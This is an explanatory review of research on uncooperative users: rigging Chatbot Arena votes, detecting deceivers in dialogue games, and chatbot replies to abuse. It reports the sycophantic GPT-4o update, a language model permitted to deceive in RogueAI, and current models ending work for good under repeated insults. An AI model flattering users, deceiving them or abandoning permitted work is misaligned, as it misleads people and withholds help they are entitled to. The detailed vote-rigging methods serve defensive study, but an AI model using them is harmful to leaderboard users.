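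It also involved no training, so it doesn't overturn the WildBench results. The models in WildBench were answering new questions, so there was no complaint for the judge to overlook. The filter may explain more of the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues did not remove personal complaints before training. A better test would train on filtered complaints and then use tasks where a judge's preferences don't matter, such as writing code that has to run.

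### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. The formula is the one that Shejole and colleagues used for an ideal rater, on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time. The software finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes and sorts the models by rating.

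Suppose A really is better than B in 70% of comparisons, and 100 of 1,000 votes are bad. The 900 good votes give A 630 wins. What happens next depends on the kind of bad vote:

| The other 100 votes | A's wins | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also good | 700 | 70% | 147 |
| Random | 680 | 68% | 131 |
| All for A | 730 | 73% | 173 |
| All for B | 630 | 63% | 92 |

If a share r of the votes is random and the true win rate is p, the measured rate is (1 − r)p + r/2. This is closer to one half than p but on the same side of it, so with enough votes the better model still ranks first. Partisan votes can reverse the ranking. Once about 29% of all votes are automatic votes for B, the weaker model, B appears to be better.

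*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tested three kinds of bad annotation. Apathetic voters choose at random, like the lazy trolls in SafetyMix. Adversarial voters always choose the model they want to promote. Arbitrary votes come from people who try to answer well but have no clear basis for choosing.

For the first two kinds, the researchers altered part of a public set of 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models and followed the ranks of three models:

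| Model | Original rank | 10% random votes | 10% partisan votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to five places, matches the results for random votes but understates the effect of partisan ones. The shifts from random votes also look like chance. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places when 5% of votes were random, but rose five when 10% were. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the data, so a few votes could change their rank among models with similar scores. Larger samples should make such jumps rarer.

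To study arbitrary votes, Zhao and colleagues had four motivated computer science students compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time but agreed little, with kappa ranging from −0.12 to 0.27. Filters based on disagreement would therefore work poorly here too. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models instead, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. They could not estimate how many of Arena's voters are apathetic.

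### Deliberate vote rigging

Arena hides the models' names during voting, but an attacker can often identify the models from their replies. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a collaboration with Arena's developers, describes a method that uses little more than word counts. The attacker sends a chosen prompt to many models in advance and trains a simple classifier to recognize one model's replies. With the best prompts, the classifier was more than 95% accurate for most models.

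In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, moving the fifth-ranked model up to fourth took 322 votes, and moving it up to first took 3,127. Raising the last of the 129 models four places took only 381. But the target model rarely appears, so collecting those 3,127 votes required sending about 206,000 prompts.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoid most of this waiting by rigging every comparison, including those without the target model. This works because ratings are relative. If model B is just above the target, votes against B lower its rating, whichever model it faces.

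In an idealized simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target model's ranking by about ten places on average. Voting only when the target appeared raised it by about four. In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models and a classifier that sometimes made mistakes, the stronger method still raised it by about five places.

The two studies examined several defenses:

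- Requiring accounts and limiting votes. With no protection, the attack would cost about $440, almost all of it for training the classifier. Logins and daily limits force the attacker to obtain many accounts.
- Discounting repeated prompts. The attacker then has to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each.
- Looking for unusual voters. This catches people who vote at random when the target is absent, but an attacker can copy the public ranking in those comparisons and look normal. Arena could publish slightly altered ratings to expose such copying, at the cost of a less accurate leaderboard.
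- Discarding unlikely votes. Min and colleagues removed votes against a model that past results gave at least a 70% chance of winning. Their attacks still gained six or seven places. The rule also deletes honest votes for the weaker model, which exaggerates the gap between the two.

None of these measures would stop an attacker who votes honestly but chooses the prompts. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added votes to a set of about 100,000 from Arena. Adding copies of real Hungarian comparisons moved one model from 33rd to 18th because it did well in that language. A leaderboard could limit this by giving each language or type of prompt a fixed weight.

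Having more votes gives a leaderboard some protection. Fleisig and colleagues found that moving a model up two or three places took up to 2% of the total votes, and that the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000. But models with similar scores are easier to reorder. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that leaderboards for vision, web design and search are similarly fragile.

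One remedy is to publish how many bad votes each result could withstand without changing, as *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) proposes. If A leads B by 100 votes in direct comparisons, A stays ahead even if 99 forged votes for B are added. But A stays ahead only if no more than 49 votes are switched from A to B, because each switch narrows the gap by two.

All of these attacks were simulated. At the time of the first 2025 study, Arena said it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. However, Zhao and colleagues had sent the live site 100 automated prompts in October 2024 and gotten past its bot detection. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

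### Arena's current safeguards

Arena, then called LMArena, has since made its vote filtering stricter, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). In July 2025, it tightened its limit on how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also strengthened a filter for conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity. In September, it began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to exclude those who vote arbitrarily. The changelog doesn't explain how the filter distinguishes them from people with unusual tastes.

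Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. This gives little protection against manipulation, since 100 partisan votes would make up 10% of that minimum. Arena marks scores from pre-release tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the results.

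In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from the 10% of ordinary chats it had been turning into comparisons, which probably brought in more uninterested voters. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these voters favored the answer on the left, and that the ranking now corrects for this. Careless clicking could produce such a bias, but so could reading the left answer first. The correction removes the average bias, but careless votes still make the models harder to tell apart.

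Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents partly by implicit feedback, including how often users express disapproval or retry a request. Until Arena changed it in September, one of these measures rewarded models for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them but gave no credit for avoiding the mistake.

Other sites try to prevent careless votes. TTS Arena, which compares synthetic voices, makes people listen to enough of both clips before they can vote and requires an account at least 30 days old. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, a vote changes the public ratings only if the site picked the sentence at random and the voter left it unchanged, which also makes it harder to favor a model by choosing the sentence.

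### The GPT-4o update

Sincere ratings can mislead training too, as with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI wrote that May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its general release seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong. It did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery they caused.

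## Can a system recognise an uncooperative user during a conversation?

A system can sometimes recognise uncooperative users when the task lets it check their answers against one another. Wording alone is a poor guide, and a user who lies consistently may give no sign of it in the conversation. The system may also have to judge a user after only five answers, whereas filters for ratings and votes can draw on a long record.

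### A guessing game with deceivers

Sicilia and colleagues studied this problem with GuessWhat?!, a game in which two players look at the same picture. The answerer knows which object is the target. The questioner asks yes-or-no questions and then picks the target from a list.

In the modified version, the answerer is sometimes uncooperative and tries to make the questioner pick the wrong object. The questioner doesn't know which kind of answerer it has. At the end, it must simultaneously guess the target and whether the answerer was cooperative, so it can't use the result of one guess to make the other.

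In 3,746 games, paid participants deceived a computer questioner that had trained only on cooperative games. The questioner found the target 19% of the time, compared with 52.3% for similar questioners on a separate cooperative test set. Computer players generated that test set, so honesty was not the only difference between the two sets of games, but the gap is large.

The participants mainly used three strategies:

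- Repeating one answer, such as "no", to every question.
- Contradiction, which means working out the right answer and giving the opposite.
- Pretending that another object was the target.

Contradicting the truth produces a different pattern of answers from pretending that another object is the target. Suppose the picture shows a dining table, an orange, an apple and some cups, and the table is the target. The questioner asks whether the target is food, whether it is an orange and whether it is an apple. Someone who contradicts the truth says yes three times, which fits no object in the picture. But someone who pretends that the orange is the target says yes, yes and no, as an honest person would if the orange were the target. No detector, however capable, can distinguish that deceiver from the honest person using these answers alone. A difference could only appear across many games, for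 instance if deceivers tended to choose conspicuous objects.

Repetition is easier to spot, and 19% of the deceptive games had the same answer to every question. But if honest answers are yes or no with equal probability, about 6% of honest five-question games will also contain a single repeated answer (2 × 0.5⁵). A game with one repeated answer is therefore deceptive about 75% of the time when half of all answerers are deceivers, but about 14% of the time when 5% are.

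### The theorem

Sicilia and colleagues asked whether a questioner must choose between finding the target object and detecting deceptive answerers. Their main theorem relates the questioner's two error rates. The object error is the share of games in which the questioner picks the wrong object, and the detection error is the share in which it misjudges whether the answerer is deceptive.

Let p be the share of games with an uncooperative answerer. An object-guesser g is a rule that turns a picture and a dialogue into a guess about the target. Its error is E_c(g) in cooperative games and E_u(g) in uncooperative ones, so its overall error is

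E(g) = p · E_u(g) + (1 − p) · E_c(g)

The cooperation gap has a minus sign instead:

Δ(g) = p · E_u(g) − (1 − p) · E_c(g)

It is large when a guesser does badly against uncooperative answerers and well with cooperative ones.

Now take the detector that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample of m games. Theorem 4.1 puts a ceiling on how often it will be wrong in future games. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any two object-guessers g and h,

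detection error ≤ p + E(g) − Δ(h) + C

All the errors on the right are those in the sample, and p is the sample's share of uncooperative games. C allows for an unrepresentative sample:

C = (4 + √(d · log(2em/d))) / (δ√(2m))

Here d measures how complex the available detectors are (their VC dimension), and C shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The theorem also requires that the available detectors include every rule of the form "call the answerer uncooperative whenever g and h pick different objects".

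This rule, called D here, is the key to the proof:

1. A standard result in learning theory says that a detector's future error exceeds its error on the sample by at most C, with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. The chosen detector makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, so it does at least as well there as D.
3. D misses an uncooperative answerer when g and h agree. They must disagree whenever h is wrong and g is right, which happens in at least E_u(h) − E_u(g) of uncooperative games. The misses are therefore at most p(1 + E_u(g) − E_u(h)) of all games.
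4. D raises a false alarm when g and h disagree about a cooperative game. At least one of them must then be wrong, so the false alarms are at most (1 − p)(E_c(g) + E_c(h)) of all games.

Adding the limits in steps 3 and 4 gives p + E(g) − Δ(h), and step 1 adds C.

### What the theorem guarantees

If g and h are the same guesser, the errors against uncooperative answerers cancel out. Leaving C aside, the ceiling becomes

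p + 2(1 − p) · E_c(g)

If 30% of answerers are uncooperative and the guesser is wrong in 20% of cooperative games, the ceiling on D's error rate is 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.58. A detector that always guessed "cooperative" would be wrong only 30% of the time, and the ceiling can never be lower than that. With only one guesser there can be no disagreement, so D never calls anyone uncooperative.

A useful guarantee therefore needs two different guessers, one that deceivers usually fool and one that they usually don't. Suppose both are wrong in 5% of cooperative games, while g is wrong in 20% of uncooperative games and h in 90%. With p still at 30%, the ceiling is

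0.3 × (1 + 0.2 − 0.9) + 0.7 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.16

This is well below 30%. But if a deceiver fools every guesser equally often, the theorem promises nothing better than always guessing "cooperative".

The guessers in the study were far from accurate enough. One of the questioners picked the wrong object in 48.8% of fully cooperative games. If both guessers were that weak and half of the answerers were uncooperative, h's error against deceivers would have to exceed g's by more than 97.6 percentage points. C is also too large, since with 23,000 games and δ at 5% it is at least 0.37 even without the term containing d. Sicilia and colleagues accept that such limits are very loose, and use the theorem to choose a strategy rather than to calculate error rates.

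For that purpose they define an "effective" uncooperative answerer as one against whom each guesser's error varies by no more than a small margin ε, whatever questions the questioner asks. Better questions make little difference with such answerers, so if new questions reduce the overall errors of both guessers by more than ε, the improvement comes mainly from cooperative games, and the upper bound on the detection error falls.

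A questioner that focuses on its task should therefore also expose people who obstruct it, without setting traps for them. I think this is the most useful idea in the paper, though a lower upper limit on the error does not guarantee a lower error.

### The experiment

Sicilia and colleagues tested the idea with small neural networks. They trained cooperative answerers on the original game and uncooperative ones on the 3,746 deceptive games. They trained questioners by trial and error, rewarding some for finding the target, some for recognizing uncooperative answerers and some for both. The tests used about 23,000 image-object pairs, with five questions per game and varying shares of cooperative answerers.

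The questioner rewarded only for finding the target also recognized uncooperative answerers far better than chance, and better than a questioner without reward training. But the questioner rewarded only for recognizing them was consistently worse at finding the target than the one without reward training, and did almost as badly as random guessing when most answerers were uncooperative. Rewarding both goals gave a reasonable compromise. Object errors against uncooperative answerers were fairly stable across strategies, so these answerers behaved roughly as the definition of "effective" requires.

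The researchers also varied what the uncooperative answerer could see. When it saw only the target and the latest question, the questioner's object error was at most 74.9%, at 95% confidence. When it also saw the earlier dialogue, the picture or both, the error was between 75.2% and 75.7%. The effect was tiny, though memory may help a deceiver stay consistent.

The main weakness is that the questioners trained and played against the same artificial answerer, so they may have learned patterns in its answers rather than how to recognize uncooperative people in general. A test against new human deceivers would be much more convincing.

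### Where the result may fail

The theory works best for users who do obvious damage. Someone who lies once in ten answers barely changes the questioner's overall success. The damage may also be invisible during the conversation. When the man with the healing knee falsely claims to have finished his exercises, the rehabilitation program records a success, so it has no failure to learn from.

A detector can also mistake a willing user for an uncooperative one. Someone who misreads a question, or whose words the system mishears, can end up with answers that fit no object in the picture. The study had no separate group of confused but willing users, so its results do not show whether a detector could tell them from deceivers. It also did not include uninterested users. Someone who clicks "no" to get through a form looks just like a deceiver who repeats one answer, so a detector might correctly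 call both uncooperative without identifying which one is trying to mislead it.

The theory also assumes that the questions do not affect how many people are uncooperative. That is true in the game, where chance determines the number before the first question. It is less plausible for a service whose users get angry when it misunderstands them.

Finally, the questioner chooses from a finite list of targets. Sicilia and colleagues suggest that the theory could apply to a bank's assistant that asks questions to find out which account a customer wants. But the bank would need past conversations labeled with what each customer really wanted and whether they had cooperated, which it probably doesn't have. In open-ended talk, there may be no list of goals and no outcome the system could count as a failure.

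### Clues in the wording

Another approach is to look for signs of lying in the user's language. Psychologists have proposed many such signs. Liars might write shorter sentences because lying takes effort, avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie, or describe fewer sights and sounds because they have no real memory to draw on.

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) found little evidence for signs of deception in written arguments. They asked people to argue for a statement and to report whether they believed it. To separate lying from being wrong, they counted an argument as deceptive if it went against its writer's belief, even if the statement was true. In three collections of these arguments, in German and English, the usual signs had almost no correlation with deception. Trained classifiers and large language models both performed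 near chance.

Some of the same models did well on older datasets, which Velutharambath and colleagues attribute to quirks in how researchers collected the data. Similar quirks may explain a seemingly good result in *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025). OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 74.5% of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, after a warning that the text might be deceptive. But the real reviews came from genuine sources, while the dataset's creators commissioned the fake ones, so o3 may have recognized differences between the sources rather than signs of lying.

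The warning also mattered. After it, o3 caught 75% of the fakes, compared with 59% when asked neutrally whether the writer was lying. GPT-4.1 called 93% of the reviews truthful even with the warning. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock) also found that GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deception unless asked about it, and a user of a deployed assistant has no reason to ask.

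A model can also be too suspicious. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. Its best accuracy was 57.7%. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies the model recognized 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. If 5% of a service's users were lying, a detector with those rates would flag about 81% of all users, and only 5.3% of the people it flagged would be liars, which is hardly better than flagging people at random.

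These models are old, and current ones may do better, but even a better model could treat some groups unfairly. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which people speaking a second language gave simpler, less detailed accounts that resembled lies. A detector that relied on such signs would wrongly suspect many of these speakers.

### Broken obligations

A system can also analyse what each message does in the conversation. *Measuring Non-cooperation in Dialogue* (Plüss and Piwek, 2016) starts from the idea that conversations create obligations. In a political interview, for example, the politician must accept a new and reasonable question and then give a relevant, complete answer.

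In this method, people first label what each part of the transcript does, such as asking or rejecting a question, and whether it is relevant, accurate and new. A program then counts how often each speaker follows or breaks the rules for their role. The degree of cooperation is the share of these cases where the speaker followed the rules, so a politician who followed them 12 times and broke them four times would score 0.75.

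Plüss and Piwek compared the scores for six interviews with the judgments of 54 survey respondents. The correlation was 0.753 for interviewers and 0.271 for politicians, but neither was statistically significant with so few interviews. The method still identified the better-behaved speaker in all six, which would happen by chance one time in 64.

This approach is better suited to detecting evasion than lies. Annotators marked nearly all of the politicians' answers as accurate, and agreed no better than chance about the exceptions. They also had to label everything by hand, though a language model could probably do much of that now. Choosing the rules is a bigger difficulty for a deployed system. A patient who responds "Why do you need to know that?" has not answered the question, but may just want an explanation first.

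### What a liar stands to gain

The most precise detector in this group of studies uses both a message's wording and its likely consequences. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025) built it for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. A player might promise to support an ally's attack and then invade the ally instead.

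The detector, CTRL-D, first extracts the proposed moves from a message. It then uses Cicero, an AI agent that plays Diplomacy well, to estimate three quantities:

- Bait: how much the recipient would gain by accepting the proposal if the sender kept the promise.
- Switch: how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it.
- Edge: how much the sender would gain from the recipient's acceptance while following a different plan.

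A small neural network combines these numbers with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. Its precision was therefore 95%, but it missed about three-quarters of the lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model given the message, the board and Cicero's predicted moves, caught 55% of the lies, but it flagged almost half of all messages, and fewer than 10% of the messages it flagged were lies.

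CTRL-D's precision fell to 72.7% on a larger collection of games, where human reviewers checked the flagged messages against the players' moves. That was still far higher than Llama's. But CTRL-D only works on messages that contain an explicit proposal, and 41 of the 61 lies it missed in the first test did not.

This fits Sicilia and colleagues' idea that the task can expose an uncooperative user. It also suggests that detection might be practical when lying would bring the user a gain the system can measure. A shop's dialogue system could estimate what a customer would gain from a false refund claim and check the claim against delivery records. It would have much less evidence about someone who lies for fun, with no such gain.

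### Language models as interrogators

Newer tests put language models into longer conversations with deceivers, but none quite repeats the GuessWhat?! experiment. *MedDialBench* (2026) comes closest. Five large language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, play doctors who question a simulated patient for up to 20 turns before making a diagnosis. The benchmark has 85 cases, each with one ordinary version and 16 in which the patient behaves adversarially in different ways or to different degrees. But the doctor has to name only the illness, and doesn't have to make a second guess, as in the modified GuessWhat?!, about whether the other speaker was cooperative.

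*RogueAI* (2026) reverses the roles by having a person question two language models and try to identify the one that has permission to deceive. In 415 completed games, people were right 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple rule based on the helpfulness, brevity and hesitancy of each model's answers was right 75.6% of the time. So the deceptive model was detectably less helpful, but most people failed to use this clue. However, the rule compared two models in the same game, while a deployed system usually has only one user to assess, and some honest people are naturally brief and hesitant.

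Honest people may also have reasons to hold back. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), language models play Werewolf, in which two hidden werewolves try to eliminate the other players. The doctor, an honest player who secretly protects others, received a higher average suspicion score (60.8%) than the werewolves (53.3%). Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to honest players withholding information or hedging. The scores may be unreliable, since the abstract gives 7,320 statements and the results table only 324. Still, a chatbot seems likely to make the same mistake with a user who won't give their address.

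Deceivers who use language models may be harder to catch. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) had GPT-4 Turbo try to identify the deceivers from transcripts of Mafia, a similar game. The model did worse on 35 games between GPT-4o agents than on 28 games between people. The agents may have lied better, as Kao concludes, or the human games may have contained more clues of other kinds.

A system can also take part in the conversation instead of judging a finished transcript. In an earlier study, Azaria, Richardson and Kraus built an agent that joined a text discussion as an ordinary member and helped the group catch a deceiver. Such an agent can ask a question that distinguishes between two explanations, as a good questioner does in GuessWhat?!. With a current model, asking such questions may be more promising than looking for suspicious words, but it would not help against someone who can answer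 every question consistently.

### Adapting without a verdict

A system can estimate how willing a user is to go along with it and adjust to that, so it may not need to decide whether the user is uncooperative. *Interacting with Non-Cooperative User* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called I-Pro for a chatbot that tries to steer a conversation towards a chosen topic, for example from the actor Andy Lau to the film "Raging Fire". A user who dislikes the chatbot's topics may start talking about something else.

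At each turn, I-Pro ranks the possible next topics by how close they are to the goal and by how much the user would probably like them. It then gives each topic a score:

score = w · closeness rank + (1 − w) · preference rank

The weight w depends on how long the conversation has lasted, how far away the goal is, how satisfied the user seems and how often they have cooperated. With a difficult user, I-Pro lowers w and chooses more topics the user likes.

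Lei and colleagues tested it on simulated users with low, medium and high tolerance. These users followed the chatbot while satisfied, changed the subject when their satisfaction fell below one threshold and left when it fell below another.

| Method | Goal completion | User satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the topic closest to the goal | 57.0% | 53.5% |
| Always choose the user's favorite topic | 1.2% | 62.1% |
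| I-Pro | 29.7% | 59.3% |

The goal score gives less credit for reaching the goal slowly, so it is somewhat lower than the share of conversations that reached it. I-Pro beat three existing methods on both measures, but a strategy of heading straight for the goal reached it almost twice as often as I-Pro did. Whether 5.8 points of satisfaction justify reaching the goal less often depends on what the chatbot is for. A film fan may enjoy digressions, but a chatbot should probably reach the goal when a patient needs to report a symptom.

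I-Pro adapted to different users. Its average weight on the goal rose from 0.37 with the least tolerant simulated users to 0.51 with the most tolerant. Removing its estimates of user satisfaction and cooperation lowered both scores, which suggests that tracking them is useful.

The test was easy in other ways. The simulated users exchanged topics and exact preference scores with the chatbot instead of sentences, and they never lied about what they liked. Lei and colleagues also ran each method 100 times and averaged only the results that no other run had beaten on both measures, so the scores look better than those of a typical run. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) found that agents with more practical tasks also struggle when simulated customers go off topic.

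Adapting in this way has one clear advantage over detection, because its mistakes do less harm. If a detector wrongly flags an honest user, the system may accuse or ignore them. When I-Pro makes a mistake, the user spends a few more turns talking about a film they like.

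## How should a system respond to abuse?

Changing the subject is the best-tested response to abuse. In a field experiment with Alexa users, it roughly halved the share of conversations in which people were offensive again, while politely declining to discuss the remark rarely stopped anyone. But the experiment tested a social chatbot, which can talk about anything. An assistant that is helping someone fix a program has less reason to change the subject. Current models differ greatly in whether they keep working when a user insults them.

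### The possible replies

Suppose a customer types "You're useless, you stupid machine" while a shop's chatbot is tracing a lost parcel. The chatbot could:

- Ignore the insult and report where the parcel is.
- Deflect it: "We were discussing your parcel, not me."
- Joke: "The printer says the same about me."
- Refuse politely: "I'd rather not respond to that."
- Object: "That's insulting, and it isn't OK."
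- Retaliate: "You're no genius yourself."
- Change the subject: "Let's move on. Is there a neighbor who could take the parcel?"
- Warn: "If you insult me again, I'll close this chat."
- End the conversation.

A system can combine several responses to abuse, for instance by objecting and then changing the subject. Users can't always tell which response they got, because a chatbot that ignores an insult as a matter of policy looks the same as one that failed to recognize it.

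### How systems answered harassment in 2018

Most early systems had no policy on abuse that a user could notice. In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) wrote 35 prompts based on sexually explicit remarks that users had made to the researchers' chatbot. The prompts included questions about the system's gender, sexual comments, insults and demands for sex. They tried these on 11 existing systems, a new model of their own and, for comparison, six adult chatbots built to encourage sexual talk, and sorted the 689 replies by type.

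About 40% of the replies were nonsensical, a category that also covered silence, search results and "I don't know". Another 26% were negative, which ranged from deflection to insulting the user back. Polite refusals made up only about 6% of all replies. Flirtation made up 22%, mostly because of the adult chatbots.

The commercial assistants (Alexa, Siri, Google's assistant and Microsoft's Cortana) often offered search results or said they did not understand. They tended to answer questions about their gender and became less cooperative as the prompts got more offensive. Unlike the others, Siri usually told the user off for sexual insults. Rule-based chatbots varied more. ELIZA mostly deflected, as one would expect from its imitation of a therapist, while Alice tended to play along or flirt.

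Data-driven chatbots, trained on examples of conversation, were mostly incoherent. They sometimes seemed to flirt with the user or repeated insults back. Cercas Curry and Rieser suspected that bad training data might be the cause, so they trained a model on 20,000 pairs of Reddit messages with the profanity filtered out. Its reply to a crude question about its body, "How about you ask me?", could still be read as flirting.

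The researchers concluded that the problem came from how people interpret a reply in context. That is partly right, because an innocent sentence can become suggestive when it follows a sexual remark. But filtering out swear words doesn't remove flirting that contains none, so the experiment doesn't rule out the training data as a cause.

Crowdworkers in a 2019 study by Cercas Curry and Rieser judged polite refusal the most appropriate reply to abuse, according to Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*. Li and colleagues object that such ratings measure how a reply looks to an observer, not what an abusive user does next.

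### Patience, bans and insults

Around 30% of the messages to the chatbot Mitsuku contained abuse, swearing or sex talk, Dimitropoulos reports in *When users get mean, these chatbots sass back*. Its developer, Steve Worswick, first made it patient, but this encouraged bullies because they "felt they had a weak victim to pick on."

Next, Worswick gave abusive users five warnings, each with a siren, and then banned them for a few days. This worked, but visits to his site and its advertising revenue fell. Finally, he made Mitsuku talk back. When one user called it ugly, it replied that the user's face would make an onion cry, and a few messages later the user called it "pretty cool". Worswick found that abusers became friendlier. People also shared the chatbot's comebacks on internet forums, which presumably brought back some of the traffic.

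These are one developer's impressions, and he tried the approaches one after another on a changing group of visitors. Some of the worst users may have left during the bans. Talking back could also attract people who insult the chatbot just to see what it will say, and they would seem friendly once they got a funny reply.

### An experiment with Alexa users

Between May and August 2020, Li and colleagues compared responses to abuse using a chatbot they had entered in Amazon's Alexa competition. People who told Alexa "let's chat" were connected to a randomly chosen competing chatbot, so the participants were ordinary users who didn't know they were in a study of abuse.

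The chatbot looked for 500 common offensive remarks, and for longer sentences that ended in one of them. When it found one, it picked a strategy and kept to it for the rest of the conversation:

- Avoidance: "I'd rather not talk about that."
- Asking why: "Why did you say that?"
- Empathy: the chatbot said that it would discuss the subject if it could, and that it was sorry to let the user down.
- Objection: the chatbot pointed out that the remark was inappropriate.

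The system could follow up with a question on a new topic, such as who the user's favorite musician was, and could add the user's name if the user had given one. The researchers measured how many conversations contained another offensive remark and how many turns passed before it came. If no such remark followed, they measured how long the conversation lasted.

| Reply | Conversations | Offensive again | Turns until then | Turns left if not |
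|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 1,724 | 91.8% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Avoidance, name | 867 | 93.8% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Asking why | 1,755 | 95.2% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Asking why, name | 836 | 94.7% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Avoidance, new topic | 1,759 | 46.6% | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| Objection, new topic | 1,859 | 47.1% | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| Empathy, new topic | 1,814 | 43.2% | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Avoidance, name, new topic | 860 | 40.6% | 8.6 | 16.3 |

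Introducing a new topic accounted for nearly all of the improvement. After avoidance alone, 92% of users offended again, almost always in their next turn, and most of the others stopped talking. When the system also introduced a new topic, more than half never offended again, and their conversations continued for about 13 more turns.

A refusal gives the user nothing else to respond to, so part of the benefit may come simply from asking a question. But the question has to be about something other than the abuse. "Why did you say that?" did slightly worse than avoidance. Li and colleagues had hoped it would make people reflect, but found that it invited them to repeat themselves.

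Li and colleagues describe the overall improvement as a fall from 92% to 43%, the result for empathy. The table has a lower figure, 40.6%, for avoidance with a name and a new topic. This figure is harder to interpret, because only users who volunteered a name could get that reply, and they may have been friendlier to begin with. However, users who heard their name without a new topic offended slightly more often than other users, which suggests that those who gave a name weren't friendlier.

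Empathy outperformed avoidance by about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice the standard error, and Li and colleagues say that the result needs more data. It is still interesting because users in the Arena data were more hostile after apologies, while in Li and colleagues' study, where the chatbot chose when to apologize, hostility did not rise.

A stricter test would probably not weaken the main result. The word list used to count repeat offenses also flagged some harmless remarks, but longer conversations contain more remarks to flag, so these errors make changing the topic look less effective. The experiment followed users only to the end of a conversation, so it does not show whether those who moved on to music were more polite in later conversations. The researchers left out jokes because the competition's rules required them to keep customers satisfied. They also did not test warnings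 or ending the conversation.

### Appropriate replies and effective ones

The crowdworkers' favorite reply closely resembles the avoidance script, which failed in 92% of conversations. Both results can be true because crowdworkers read an exchange and judge what a decent reply would be, whereas a user who wants to provoke the chatbot may enjoy that reply and try again.

Appropriateness still matters, since other people may hear the exchange, including children if the device is in a kitchen. The experiment suggests that designers who think a system ought to object can often have it do so with little or no increase in further abuse, as long as it then changes the subject. An objection followed by a new topic led to repeat offenses in 47.1% of conversations, compared with 46.6% for avoidance followed by a new topic.

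The evidence on whether telling people off reduces abuse is mixed. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite one study in which it failed to reduce abuse of teaching agents and another in which it reduced hate speech on Twitter.

### Current models under repeated abuse

Changing the topic suits small talk, but someone who is swearing about broken code wants the code fixed, so the system's more relevant choice is whether to keep working. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested this on eight models in July 2026. Each conversation began with a harmless request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing. Over five turns, the user moved from a neutral tone to frustration, an insult, personal abuse and finally sustained abuse. Eight scripts, each run three times in English and three times in Chinese, gave 48 conversations per model.

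Three other language models labeled the replies by majority vote. The labels distinguish two ways of withdrawing:

- Ending for good. The model states unconditionally that it won't continue and mentions no way to resume. Guey and colleagues call this "hard disengagement".
- Stepping back. The model withdraws in any other way, for example by pausing until the insults stop.

Three further labels can overlap with stepping back and with one another. They record whether the model explicitly offered more help, did any substantive work on a task and commented on how the user was treating it. These are the counts for the final turn, out of 48:

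| Model | Ended for good | Stepped back | Offered help | Did some work | Commented on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
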